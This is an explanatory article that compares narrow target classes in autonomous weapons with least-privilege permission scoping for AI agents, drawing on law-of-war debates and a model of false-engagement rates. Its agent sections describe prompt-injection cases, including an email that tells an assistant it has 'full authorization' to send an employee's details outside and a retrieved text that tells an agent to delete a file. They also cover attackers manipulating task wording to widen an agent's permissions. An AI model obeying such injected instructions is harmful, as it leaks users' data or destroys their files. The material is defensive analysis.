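# Narrow target classes as a way to contain autonomous systems

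## What it means to limit an autonomous system to a narrow target class

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that, once a person starts it, acts without asking anyone to approve each action. One long-standing way to make such a system safer is to limit what it may act on. For example, a missile can be restricted to attacking radars that are transmitting, a ship's gun to firing at fast objects heading for the ship, and an AI program that works with someone's files to opening only the files it needs for one job. The *target class* is the set of objects or tasks the designers intend the system to act on. A narrow class is precisely defined and includes only a few kinds of objects or tasks.

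A narrow target class is meant to limit the system whatever else goes wrong. A missile that reacts only to radar signals, for example, will not target a bus. But no machine can check directly whether something belongs to the class, so it checks a few measurable features instead. The danger may just move to cases where those features mislead, by accident or because an opponent has arranged it.

### How the system acts after activation

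Most guns, artillery shells and bombs apply force at a place and time that a person has picked, believing the target is there. Richard Moyes described these weapons as applying force to a "where and when" in *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. He contrasted them with another broad group that applies force to a "what". Someone activates a weapon in this second group within some limits of area and time, and its sensors then produce data about the surroundings. A mechanism or program compares the data with conditions that people have usually set beforehand, and the weapon fires if the data meet them, without a human looking at the data first. The process can be very crude, as in many landmines, where the sensor is a pressure plate and the "analysis" is the compression of a spring.

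The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons by the same process. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) stresses that the user gives up knowing exactly what will trigger a strike and precisely when and where it will happen.

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes a division of labour in which the operator chooses a category of target, such as enemy vehicles with certain features, and the machine searches for instances of it. "Target selection" can therefore refer to either step. In June 2026, the chair of a UN expert group circulated a draft definition covering weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention, yet an operator has normally already selected the kind of target. Narrowing the class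 means using that earlier human choice to rule out as much as possible before the machine starts.

### Two kinds of weapon and one kind of software

An *anti-radiation munition* homes on radio emissions, usually those of a radar. Some can wait for a target. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, which flies to an area its operator has set and searches there for radars to attack. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found only four such "loitering" weapons in service that could find, track and attack a target without human help, and the Harpy was the oldest.

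A *close-in weapon system* is a short-range automatic gun or missile system that defends a ship or site against incoming missiles and other projectiles. The US Navy's Phalanx gun entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. It selects targets by their course and speed, and crews let it fire by itself when an attack would be over before a human could respond.

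An *AI agent* is a language model that uses tools and credentials to work towards an objective, choosing its own steps. Its *permission scope* is the set of tools, data and operations it is technically able to use for a given task. Narrowing this scope confines the agent, much as a weapon designer confines a weapon by narrowing the kind of object that can set off an attack.

The guiding rule for agents is *least privilege*, which means a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder stated the rule in 1975. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* applies it to agents and calls for limiting an agent's capabilities to the minimum for its current task and adjusting them as the task changes, so that a compromised agent can do only limited damage. But *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*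 (2026) describes the rule as rarely achieved. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", which are add-on packages for agents, and confirmed that 6,590 could do more than the user's task required.

### Target class, target profile and match set

Designers represent a target class with measurable conditions, such as a radio frequency or a closing speed, because sensors cannot directly detect a category like "enemy air-defence radar". The system acts when its sensors detect these conditions, which are called the *target profile*. Diplomats and the defence industry already used the term when Article 36 published its paper, but nobody in the UN talks had discussed it in depth. Article 36 based its proposed rules on target profiles, arguing that every weapon of this kind must have one and that users can only understand the weapon if they understand what its profile covers.

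The *match set* is everything that satisfies the profile, whether or not it belongs to the class. Suppose an operator sends a radar-seeking munition against an enemy's air-defence radars. Those radars are the class, and the profile is a signal within a chosen frequency band from inside a chosen area. An enemy radar that is turned off is still in the class, but the munition passes over it because it gives no signal. If a civilian radar transmits in the same band from inside the area, it satisfies the profile despite being outside the class, and the munition can attack it without any part malfunctioning.

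If C stands for the class and M for the match set, the system works as its designers intended only where the two overlap. Things in C but not in M are *missed targets*. Things in M but not in C are the source of *false engagements*, that is, actions against something outside the class because it matched the profile. The same split appears in all three kinds of system:

| System | Target class | Conditions the system checks | In the class, no match | Outside the class, matches |
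|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation munition | Enemy air-defence radars | Signal in a set band, inside a set area | A radar that is silent | A civilian radar in the same band |
| Close-in weapon | Incoming missiles | Approaching course, speed within set limits | A missile faster than the upper limit | A friendly aircraft on a similar course and speed |
| AI agent | Reading the one report a job needs | Read access to a folder | A second file, elsewhere, that the job turns out to need | A payroll file in the same folder |

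A narrow class does not guarantee a small match set. Article 36 illustrates this with landmines. The designers of an anti-personnel mine may intend it for enemy soldiers, but a typical profile is any weight above 10 kg, which civilians, animals and vehicles can also exceed. An anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kg has a smaller match set because fewer things are that heavy, but many of them are not military vehicles. A system that recognises the sound signature of one particular enemy ship may match almost nothing else.

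Tightening the target profile reduces false engagements, but a very tight profile also misses real targets whose signals differ slightly from the expected pattern. The paper concludes that a weapon with a crude profile may need stricter control over where people use it.

An opponent can also change the match set directly by *spoofing*, which means deliberately making something match, or stop matching, the profile. For example, an opponent can add a worthless object to the match set of a radar-seeking munition by setting up a decoy transmitter, or remove a valuable one by switching off a radar.

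The most common form of deception against AI agents is *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads text in material such as a web page or an email and follows it as if its user had written it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a 2025 example that outside researchers reported. An ordinary-looking work email told the recipient's assistant that it had "full authorization" to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. The attack worked half the time in testing.

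### Why a narrow class should help

The argument for narrow target classes is that they help the person approving a system judge beforehand what it might attack. On the ICRC's reading of the law, a commander must judge at the moment of activation whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. Nobody can do that for a weapon that might attack almost anything. If the weapon reacts only to signals in one band from one valley, the commander can at least list what might set it off. The ICRC, which wants new legal limits on these weapons, agrees that the assessment is possible only under strict constraints that reduce the number of outcomes, including constraints on the type of target.

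A narrow target class also makes testing easier. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that existing weapons mostly recognise large, well-defined military objects by simple criteria, such as a tank's shape and height, and do not react to anything else. A test team can vary a handful of measurements and see where the weapon starts and stops responding. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that older air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot run on fixed rules. Engineers can therefore in principle specify their behaviour completely and trace the cause of a failure, although tragic accidents have still happened.

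ARI's point is about fixed rules, though, and a system with a narrow target class may not use them. A machine-learned classifier can have a class as narrow as "this model of tank" and still have a profile that no engineer can write down. Article 36 warns that such a classifier may falsely match things that look nothing like the target to a human.

The strongest version of the argument is that a narrow target class makes even a weapon's mistakes predictable. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, defends weapons that select radars, armoured vehicles or missiles by their signatures. It argues that if such a weapon is reliable, its errors are fairly predictable too. A commander who knows that an autonomous anti-tank weapon may attack heavy construction vehicles can check for building sites, choose another weapon, or decide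 that the military gain justifies the risk. *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, takes a similar view of the Harpy. A person sets the weapon's area and frequency range, and the Harpy cannot change them in flight, so its behaviour remains predictable even though it may still cause collateral damage.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes the even stronger claim that a software agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however well it reasons or evades controls. If that is right, the limit should not weaken as agents become more capable, an advantage few other safeguards have. But it holds only if the agent has no other route to the same resource.

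### Why the gap between class and profile matters

The system follows the target profile and cannot directly check whether an object belongs to the intended class. Article 36 writes that the profile "is always only an approximation of intent". Every benefit above therefore depends on the set of objects that match the profile being small and well understood. A reviewer who hears "it only attacks enemy radars" learns what the designers want but not yet what the weapon will hit.

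As the construction-vehicle example shows, the argument from predictable errors holds only if the commander knows both what matches the profile and which of those things are present. Article 36 describes a weapon that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines. If it fires once among five armoured vehicles and fifteen civilian ones, each equally likely to be hit, the chance of hitting a military vehicle is one in four. The same weapon with the same profile would do what its user wanted in a desert where the only vehicles were five armoured ones. Surroundings also affect reliability. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that false detections by target-recognition software rise significantly in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds.

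Deception is a harder problem than clutter because the opponent chooses where it occurs. A simple target profile is easier for a test team to map, but it is also easier for an enemy who learns it to imitate or stay outside. The ICRC lists spoofing and deceptive countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, so results from a peacetime range, where nobody is trying to fool the weapon, will tend to overstate its reliability.

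It is hard to tell from operating history how much a narrow target class prevents accidents. The ICRC notes that militaries use most autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always with an operator who can intervene. When such a weapon causes few accidents, the reason may be the narrow target class, the absence of civilians or the operator's supervision.

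Narrow classes are still useful. A munition that can attack only radio emitters is safer for a bus driver than one that attacks any vehicle. But the remaining risk comes mostly from things that match the target description without being intended targets, and it can grow if an opponent can add more of them.

### Where the comparison between a weapon and an AI agent may fail

A weapon's profile selects an object, and a match triggers the action. A permission scope only determines whether an operation that the agent proposes for other reasons can go ahead.

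Designers of software agents have an advantage over designers of munitions, because the service that receives an agent's request can refuse it. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) describes an assistant whose user asks for a summary of a file. The assistant retrieves text containing an instruction to delete the file, and tries to do so. A service that grants broad authority may carry out the deletion, while one that grants only read access can refuse the same request and keep the file intact, even though the assistant was completely deceived. A munition has no such second check. Once a decoy matches the target profile, the munition attacks unless a person intervenes. Software also avoids some sensor problems, such as those caused by bad weather, because a request names the file and the operation.

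The agent is harder to confine in other respects. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) argue that permissions specify interfaces, while people care about consequences. Permission to send mail does not restrict the content, recipients or attachments, so an agent can leak a confidential document without exceeding its permissions. An agent also writes its own requests. Wei and Xiong imagine an agent that could draft a report either from approved records on the user's own machine or by sending those records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan would follow least privilege to the letter but would still be excessive, because the task did not require disclosing the records.

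Some newer systems derive an agent's permissions from the wording of its task, which may let an attacker manipulate the scope itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the wording can be ambiguous and that someone may manipulate the prompt to request more than the user intended. With a munition, an enemy can imitate the target profile but normally can't help write it. An agent system can also make the opposite error, a false denial, by refusing an operation the task needs. This is like a munition failing to engage a valid target, and each false denial gives the user a reason to ask for broader permissions next time.

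## Choosing the class: what can be defined and what the law allows

A reviewer first has to decide what kind of object the class may contain. A narrow class is still useless if the weapon cannot recognize its members. For example, "hotels where enemy troops are sleeping tonight" covers very few buildings, and attacking one of them may be lawful, but no sensor on a munition can tell such a hotel from the one next door. A class suits an autonomous weapon only if a target profile can separate its members from other objects and those members are still lawful targets when the weapon strikes, which may be hours after anyone last checked.

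### Objects that are military by nature

Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if it passes two tests. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A *military objective by nature* passes the first test because of what it is. The ICRC puts enemy weapons, military radars, tanks, fighter jets and warships in this group. Other objects pass only while certain facts hold, as its examples show:

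| Basis | Example | What the status depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | A warship | Its military character, which rarely changes |
| Location | A hill | Where the fighting is |
| Use | A hotel housing troops | The troops still being there |
| Purpose | A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross | What the enemy intends to do |

The ICRC bases its position on this difference. A person makes the legal judgement when activating the weapon, but the strike comes later, so the class should contain only things whose status will probably stay the same in between. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a target only while it does that job. Purpose is even harder to capture in a profile, because the clues to an enemy's intentions are too varied and dependent on context to standardise.

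Objects that are military by nature are also easier to tell apart from civilian ones. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of one type of enemy submarine. A weapon that looks for utility trucks because enemy soldiers have started driving them is far more dangerous, since fleeing civilians may be driving similar ones. In case of doubt, the protocol requires that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes be presumed civilian.

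The ICRC says only that by-nature targets carry a lower risk of hitting something protected, and that users may classify them in advance "to some extent". A tank that burnt out last week may still match a profile based on shape, but destroying it would gain nothing and so fail the second test. The surroundings matter too. In one of the paper's examples, a user activates a weapon against enemy troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it as well. That would be an indiscriminate attack even though troop carriers are military by nature. Activating the weapon without knowing what else might trigger it would also be indiscriminate.

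The ICRC proposes a new treaty rule limiting autonomous weapons to by-nature targets. On its reading, existing law already makes it "difficult, if not impossible" to be sure that any other kind of object is a lawful target, but that leaves room for argument about particular cases. A reviewer who rejects a class of repurposed trucks today has to show that the weapon could not be used lawfully in the circumstances its makers expect. A treaty rule would exclude such a class at the design stage. The ICRC wants states to agree on the rule soon, while militaries still use these weapons mostly against by-nature targets and have few other systems to give up.

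### Why people make an unsuitable class

The ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier stops being a lawful target on surrendering, or when a wound leaves them defenceless, and either can happen within seconds. Laying down a rifle to surrender may look the same as raising one to fire in sensor data that captures only movements. States also disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France are among those that read it as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a request to negotiate. A civilian's legal protection can depend on motive. Someone who steals weapons from a military base to help the other side loses protection for as long as the theft lasts, but keeps it if the theft is for personal gain.

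Mine law already treats people and vehicles differently. States first tried to manage landmines with fencing, monitoring and limits on how long they stayed active. Most then decided this was not enough for mines that a person sets off and banned those in 1997, but anti-vehicle mines remain legal.

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, sees no rule that stops a machine from applying the law's presumption of civilian status. In his view, a system that holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level does what the presumption requires. Whether that level is high enough is a question about the quality of the system. But this works only if the system's confidence drops in hard cases. A classifier trained to recognise armed soldiers may be very confident about a soldier who is surrendering, because that person is still an armed soldier.

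Alongside the limits on targets, the ICRC proposes:

- a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- limits on how long a weapon operates and over what area
- limits on the scale of use, including the number of engagements
- use only where civilians and civilian objects are absent
- effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate in time, or a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism where that is not feasible

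### Whether anyone can verify the target in advance

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the people who plan or order an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that each target is a military objective. With an autonomous weapon, nobody knows at that stage which object will be the target.

The ICRC demands that users judge every possible strike before activation because, in its view, only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful, and no human chooses targets after activation. It therefore treats each strike as an attack that began at activation. It compares this with a 1996 agreement on mines, under which several of the rules for attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

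Sari argues that one part of the duty to verify targets cannot be completed when the weapon is activated. He divides verification into four tasks: gathering information about a possible target, assessing how reliable that information is, deciding the target's legal category, and confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one those findings describe. He calls the last task *individuation*. The treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which he reads as particular people or objects. An operator can know that rocket launchers are military by nature without knowing whether the object a sensor has just detected is a rocket launcher or a lorry. At activation there is no such object to examine, so the duty cannot be fully met until the weapon has selected one.

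He finds support for this in case law and military practice. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, appeal judges refused to assess the lawfulness of attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. They required a case-by-case distinction between civilian and military targets. Similarly, under NATO doctrine, a headquarters may approve a target days or weeks ahead, but whoever carries out the attack must still positively identify the target just before firing.

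Sari thinks the ICRC should drop its claim that machines may never perform any part of the legal assessment. If only humans may make that assessment, and part of it can happen only after activation, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. Yet the ICRC would allow such weapons against by-nature targets under strict limits. Sari's own test is whether a machine can do the task to the standard the law requires of people. If humans can feasibly verify the target more reliably, they must do so, other things being equal.

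Advance judgement is enough when everything that can match the profile, in the chosen area and period, is a lawful target. The user then knows that whatever the weapon hits will be a lawful target, even without knowing which object it will be. If a civilian lookalike is present, advance judgement is no longer enough, and the result depends on how well the weapon distinguishes the lookalike from a lawful target.

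Under the ICRC's approach, the user has to exclude lookalikes by choosing the class, place and time. Under Sari's, a good classifier can exclude some of them, but the reviewer then needs evidence of how good it is, and the law sets no agreed standard for how good it must be. Norway's military manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. The French and Spanish manuals require "reasonable certainty", and the British manual gives the target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". These standards were written for human judgement and don't give engineers a number to use as a matching threshold.

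The duty to avoid disproportionate civilian harm has the same timing problem, because nobody can weigh the expected harm against the military gain without knowing the target and what is around it. Sari describes three ways to handle this. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the judgement itself, which he considers beyond current AI. Or it can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which avoids the judgement but severely limits the weapon's usefulness. Breaking off also requires the sensors to recognise civilians correctly, as well as the target.

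### The division of work in two weapons

Sari works through two configurations to show how the four tasks divide between people and machines. One is based on the Harpy, the loitering munition that searches an area for radar signals. The other is based on the SPICE-250, a guided munition from the Israeli company Rafael that recognises targets with a camera.

In the Harpy configuration, people decide before launch that active enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets. They build the library of signals that represents those radars and set how close a match must be. The weapon compares the signals it senses in its area with the library and selects a particular transmitter. Sari considers the weapon's role modest for two reasons. It identifies its target by the hostile emission that defines the class, so it needs no separate judgement about what the object is. It also attacks as soon as it confirms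 a match, so it does not have to track the object for long.

The first of these reasons is slightly overstated. A signal can show which model of radar is transmitting, but the target class is *enemy* radars, and two armies may own the same model. Someone has to establish separately that no friendly or neutral radar of that model is in the area.

The SPICE-250 learns the appearance of a target type before the strike and compares it with its camera images on approach. In standard use, the pilot chooses the target type and assigns each weapon a particular target. Rafael has said that users decide, through their own policy and rules of engagement, whether the weapon may attack something else if it cannot find that target. The company has also said that a future upgrade might select a secondary target automatically.

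Sari then imagines a similar weapon with more freedom, which searches an area for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery without knowing where any of them are. It ranks what it finds, divides its attacks among them and tracks each target until impact. People still choose and approve the classes, build the profiles and set the thresholds and priorities, but the machine does more of the verification. It identifies targets by learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how closely the two correspond. It also has to track the same object from detection to impact. If "learning" means that it adjusts its own profiles or thresholds, it starts to change the class, which was the operator's legal decision.

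A reviewer should approve a configuration as well as a weapon, because the same munition may attack only an assigned target when configured one way and search for substitutes when configured another. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The ICRC holds that a state must review a system again if a change in its functioning, including through machine learning, affects how it selects or engages targets. On that view, approval for "self-propelled artillery" covers the target profile the reviewer examined and lapses when the software learns a different one.

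### A chosen target or any member of a category

The American HARM missile homes in on radar emissions, as the Harpy does. A HARM crew usually fires at a radar that someone has already identified, and the seeker only improves the missile's aim. An operator can launch a Harpy without knowing where any radar is, having chosen only a category of target rather than a particular radar.

US policy relies on this distinction. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls a system autonomous if it can select and engage targets after activation without further operator intervention. A system is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. In a September 2025 paper to the UN expert group, which Sari quotes, the United States argued for leaving missiles that lock on to a target only after launch out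 of the definition of lethal autonomous weapons. It said that operators generally fire these missiles expecting them to find the intended target.

The distinction is useful to a reviewer because a chosen target has had some human scrutiny, while a member of a category may have had none. But it describes the operator's intention and does not guarantee the result, since a missile fired at one radar can still home on another. The same hardware can also fall on either side of the distinction. As Sari notes, the missile becomes a weapon like the Harpy if the operator widens the release settings so that the seeker may accept any member of a class within a search area.

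### States that prefer existing law

Some governments think the general laws of war are sufficient and oppose a binding list of permitted classes. At a UN conference in November 2026, the United States favoured voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, according to the legal news service Jurist. Turkey took a similar position in the expert group. According to a UN transcript, it said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

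Sari quotes the chair's summary of a 2025 session, in which some delegations warned that a broad definition might restrict weapons that armed forces already use lawfully. A fixed rule on target types would likewise rule out some attacks that a commander might be able to justify under existing law, such as an autonomous attack on requisitioned trucks in a desert with no civilians for miles. The ICRC would accept this restriction in exchange for a rule that is clear to designers and does not depend on each commander's assessment of the surroundings.

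US policy treats some classes more leniently. Under the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems do not need this approval if they attack only materiel (equipment and munitions, not people) and provide local defence for crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for humans to respond to. These include close-in weapons such as the Phalanx. Similar exemptions cover supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets, and autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

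Limiting a weapon to a materiel-only class is therefore not enough by itself to exempt it from senior approval. A weapon that searches for radars to destroy, as the Harpy does, would still need that approval even though it never targets people. The directive also does not forbid autonomous weapons that target people, which is its biggest difference from the ICRC's proposal. Exempt systems still have to pass testing and legal review. Sari, writing in 2026, still cites the January 2023 version of the directive.

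### The UN text and the November 2026 conference

International talks on these weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Its expert group spent three years working on a shared text. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft, states at the start that no part of it has consensus until the whole text does.

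Under the chair's draft of 5 June 2026, as Sari reports it, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person has set the potential targets or their characteristics in advance, so narrowing the target class does not take the weapon out of the definition. The weapon falls outside only when the people behind the attack have themselves chosen a "specific target or group of targets". The definition therefore covers a Harpy searching for radars but not a missile fired at one chosen radar.

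The word "group" is the weak point. If an operator could call every radar in a valley a group of targets, the exclusion would exclude the category weapons that the definition is meant to cover. At the expert group's final session, one delegation thought that putting "specific" before "group of targets" might make the text more precise, according to a UN transcript. Another delegation, in a separate UN transcript, opposed adding "and the moment of engagement" to the exclusion. It argued that once a person has determined the target, the critical judgement has already been made, whenever the strike occurs.

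The June draft also says that these weapons must be used only in line with the laws of war and under an appropriate level of human judgement and control, which need not be constant or direct. It calls for a human to assess the legal obligations. Sari objects that the draft does not specify which parts of target selection a machine may perform, and that its wording on human assessment could support either his view or the ICRC's.

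After the June text, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair later told a UN preparatory committee. The treaty's 128 member states met in Geneva in November for a review conference, where many wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such negotiations or were open to them, according to Jurist.

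They did not get that mandate. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account of the final night, at around two in the morning of 21 November the proposal still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

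The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss presidency called this arrangement a "significant step forward", while Løvold argues that it lets either Russia or the United States veto any later move towards binding rules. In the meantime, a reviewer must judge a proposed class under the general laws of war, national policy and the treaties that cover particular weapons.

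### A narrow-class rule in the cluster munitions treaty

One of those treaties makes narrow targeting a condition of legality. For the states that have joined it, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions over an area. It exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is "designed to detect and engage a single target object", and has an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The exemption suits sensor-fused munitions, whose submunitions scan the ground for a vehicle. A legal commentary that the ICRC cites takes the word "object" as a sign that the drafters meant vehicles and equipment, not people.

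The drafters wanted to avoid indiscriminate effects over a wide area and did not trust the targeting condition alone to achieve this. The cap on submunitions limits how many times one munition can pick the wrong object. The self-destruction and self-deactivation features reduce the danger to anyone who later comes across a submunition that found no target.

The targeting condition is fairly weak. It concerns what the submunition is designed to do and sets no maximum error rate. It also requires a single target object without specifying that the object must be military. A submunition that reliably picks out one vehicle but cannot tell an army lorry from a farmer's would seem to satisfy it. How often a submunition would hit the farmer's lorry depends on how many lorries of each kind are in the area it searches and how well its sensor distinguishes them.

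## Calculating how often the system will act on the wrong object

*Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) models a munition that flies over an area looking for one target and attacks the first object it identifies as that target. The paper comes from the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school. The model's main inputs are the number of lookalikes in the area and the sensor's ability to tell them from the target. An attack uses up the munition, so a munition that hits the wrong object can no longer attack the target.

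### The false target attack rate

A lookalike here is any object outside the class that could fool the recognition software, such as a lorry about the size and shape of a missile launcher. Let η (eta) be the average number of lookalikes per square kilometre, and let P(false attack | encounter) be the chance that the munition attacks a lookalike when its sensor passes over one. The *false target attack rate* is then

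α = η × P(false attack | encounter)

α is the number of false engagements expected per square kilometre searched if the munition could keep flying after each one. If an area of 50 km² holds five lookalikes on average, their density η is 0.1 per km². A munition that accepts one in ten lookalikes as a target then has an α of 0.01 per km².

The acceptance probability depends on the sensor and its software, but the density depends on the place, so the same munition can have a different α in different places. Jacques expects a much lower rate when a munition searches for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than when it searches for a command van near a highway intersection. If a manufacturer quotes a single rate, a reviewer should ask what landscape the manufacturer assumed.

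If there are several kinds of lookalike, the reviewer multiplies density by acceptance probability for each kind and adds the results. In one of the paper's examples, 60% of the lookalikes are of a kind that the munition accepts 5% of the time, 10% are of a kind it accepts 10% of the time, and 30% are of a kind it accepts 20% of the time. The average acceptance probability is therefore 10%. The last kind accounts for 60% of the false attacks despite being 30% of the lookalikes, so better software would help most with that kind.

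### The confusion matrix

The acceptance probabilities come from a *confusion matrix*, a table showing how often the software gives each answer for each kind of object. The simplest version has two kinds of object and two answers:

| Software's answer | Object is a target | Object is a lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| "Target" | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "Not a target" | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Each column adds up to 1 because the software always gives one of two answers. The model uses the two numbers in the top row, the chance of recognising a real target and the chance of accepting a lookalike. Testers can estimate both by flying the sensor over known objects without releasing the munition.

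Two equally narrow target classes can have very different error rates. In *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993) tested software that looked for tanks, armoured personnel carriers and howitzers in radar images. It labelled 14% of the man-made clutter that reached its final stage as personnel carriers, and none of it as tanks or howitzers. A munition restricted to personnel carriers would therefore have attacked some of this clutter, while one restricted to tanks would have attacked none. Only about fifteen clutter objects reached the final stage, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

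The matrix also depends on image quality. In *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997) trained a classifier on ten military vehicles, then tested it on two types of truck that it had not learned and should have rejected as "unknown". At a radar resolution of 0.3 metres, it rejected 438 of 499 truck images. At one metre it rejected only 197, so the false acceptance rate rose from 12% to 61%. For a munition that attacks all ten vehicle types, α would be about five times as high at the coarser resolution over the same ground.

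### The chance of reaching the target

The model assumes that lookalikes are scattered at random, independently of one another. The number of false attacks the software would order while the munition searches an area *a* then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of random events that occur at a steady average rate. The average is αa, and the chance of no false attack is e^(−αa).

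The target is equally likely to be anywhere in the total search area A, so the chance that it lies in any small strip of area da is da/A. The munition can find it there only if it has not already attacked a lookalike, which has probability e^(−αa). Multiplying the two and adding up all the strips gives

P(encounter) = (1/A) ∫ e^(−αa) da, from 0 to A = (1 − e^(−αA)) / (αA)

After encountering the target, the munition must recognise it and destroy it. If it does each with probability 0.8, the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.8 × P(encounter), which cannot exceed 0.64 even with no lookalikes.

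The same reasoning gives the chance of a false engagement. The search can end with an attack on the target, an attack on a lookalike, or no attack. An attack on the target has probability 0.8 × P(encounter). For no attack, the munition must fail to recognise the target and also accept no lookalike anywhere in the area, which has probability 0.2 × e^(−αA). Whatever is left is the chance of a false engagement:

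P(false engagement) = 1 − [0.8 × P(encounter) + 0.2 × e^(−αA)]

Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, derived the same formula. For a search area of 50 km², the results are:

| α (per km²) | False attacks expected in 50 km² if the munition never stopped | Chance of success | Chance of a false engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
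| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.84 |

With an α of 0.01, or only one false attack per 100 km², a quarter of the munitions would hit the wrong object. The formulas depend only on the product αA, so doubling the area has the same effect as doubling the rate.

The 0.25 figure applies only if the area contains a real target. If the intelligence is wrong and there is none, only a lookalike can end the search early, and the chance of a false engagement rises to 1 − e^(−αA), or about 0.39. A reviewer should calculate this case as well, because the target's location is usually uncertain when a weapon is sent to search for it.

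### Adding decoys

In this model, spoofing raises α. Suppose an opponent scatters ten decoys over the 50 km² and the munition has a 50% chance of accepting each one. The decoys add 0.2 objects per km², which raises α by half that amount, from 0.01 to 0.11. The chance of a false engagement rises from about 0.25 to about 0.85, and the chance of success falls from 0.50 to 0.12.

These decoy numbers are an illustration based on the model, and only trials can show how often real decoys work. But in this calculation, an opponent can make the munition act on the wrong object more often even with decoys that fail half the time, and without any change to the munition or its target class.

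The 0.85 probability of acting on the wrong object is not the chance of killing a civilian, because hitting a worthless decoy in an empty field may harm nobody. Decoys also protect other lookalikes by using up the munition first. But if the opponent puts decoys beside houses, the same probability is much more worrying.

### When a narrower class makes more attacks wrong

So far the munition has had one target. If the area contains many, scattered at random with density ηT, the munition comes across targets it recognises at a rate of 0.8ηT per km² and lookalikes it accepts at a rate of α. It attacks whichever comes first, so the correct share of its attacks is

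0.8ηT / (0.8ηT + α)

A munition that may attack any of several types of armoured vehicle might have ηT at 0.1 per km² and α at 0.01. The share of its attacks made on real targets is then 0.08/0.09, or 89%. If the class includes only one rare type, so that ηT falls to 0.01, and the software still accepts the same lorries and tractors as before, the share drops to 0.008/0.018, or 44%. More than half the attacks are now on the wrong object, even though the software is no more likely to mistake a given lookalike for a target.

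Narrowing the class also raises the chance that one munition makes a false engagement somewhere in 50 km², from 0.11 to 0.33. A munition with the narrow class flies longer, so it has more opportunities to make a mistake, whereas one with the broad class usually expends itself on a real target before it meets a lookalike it would accept.

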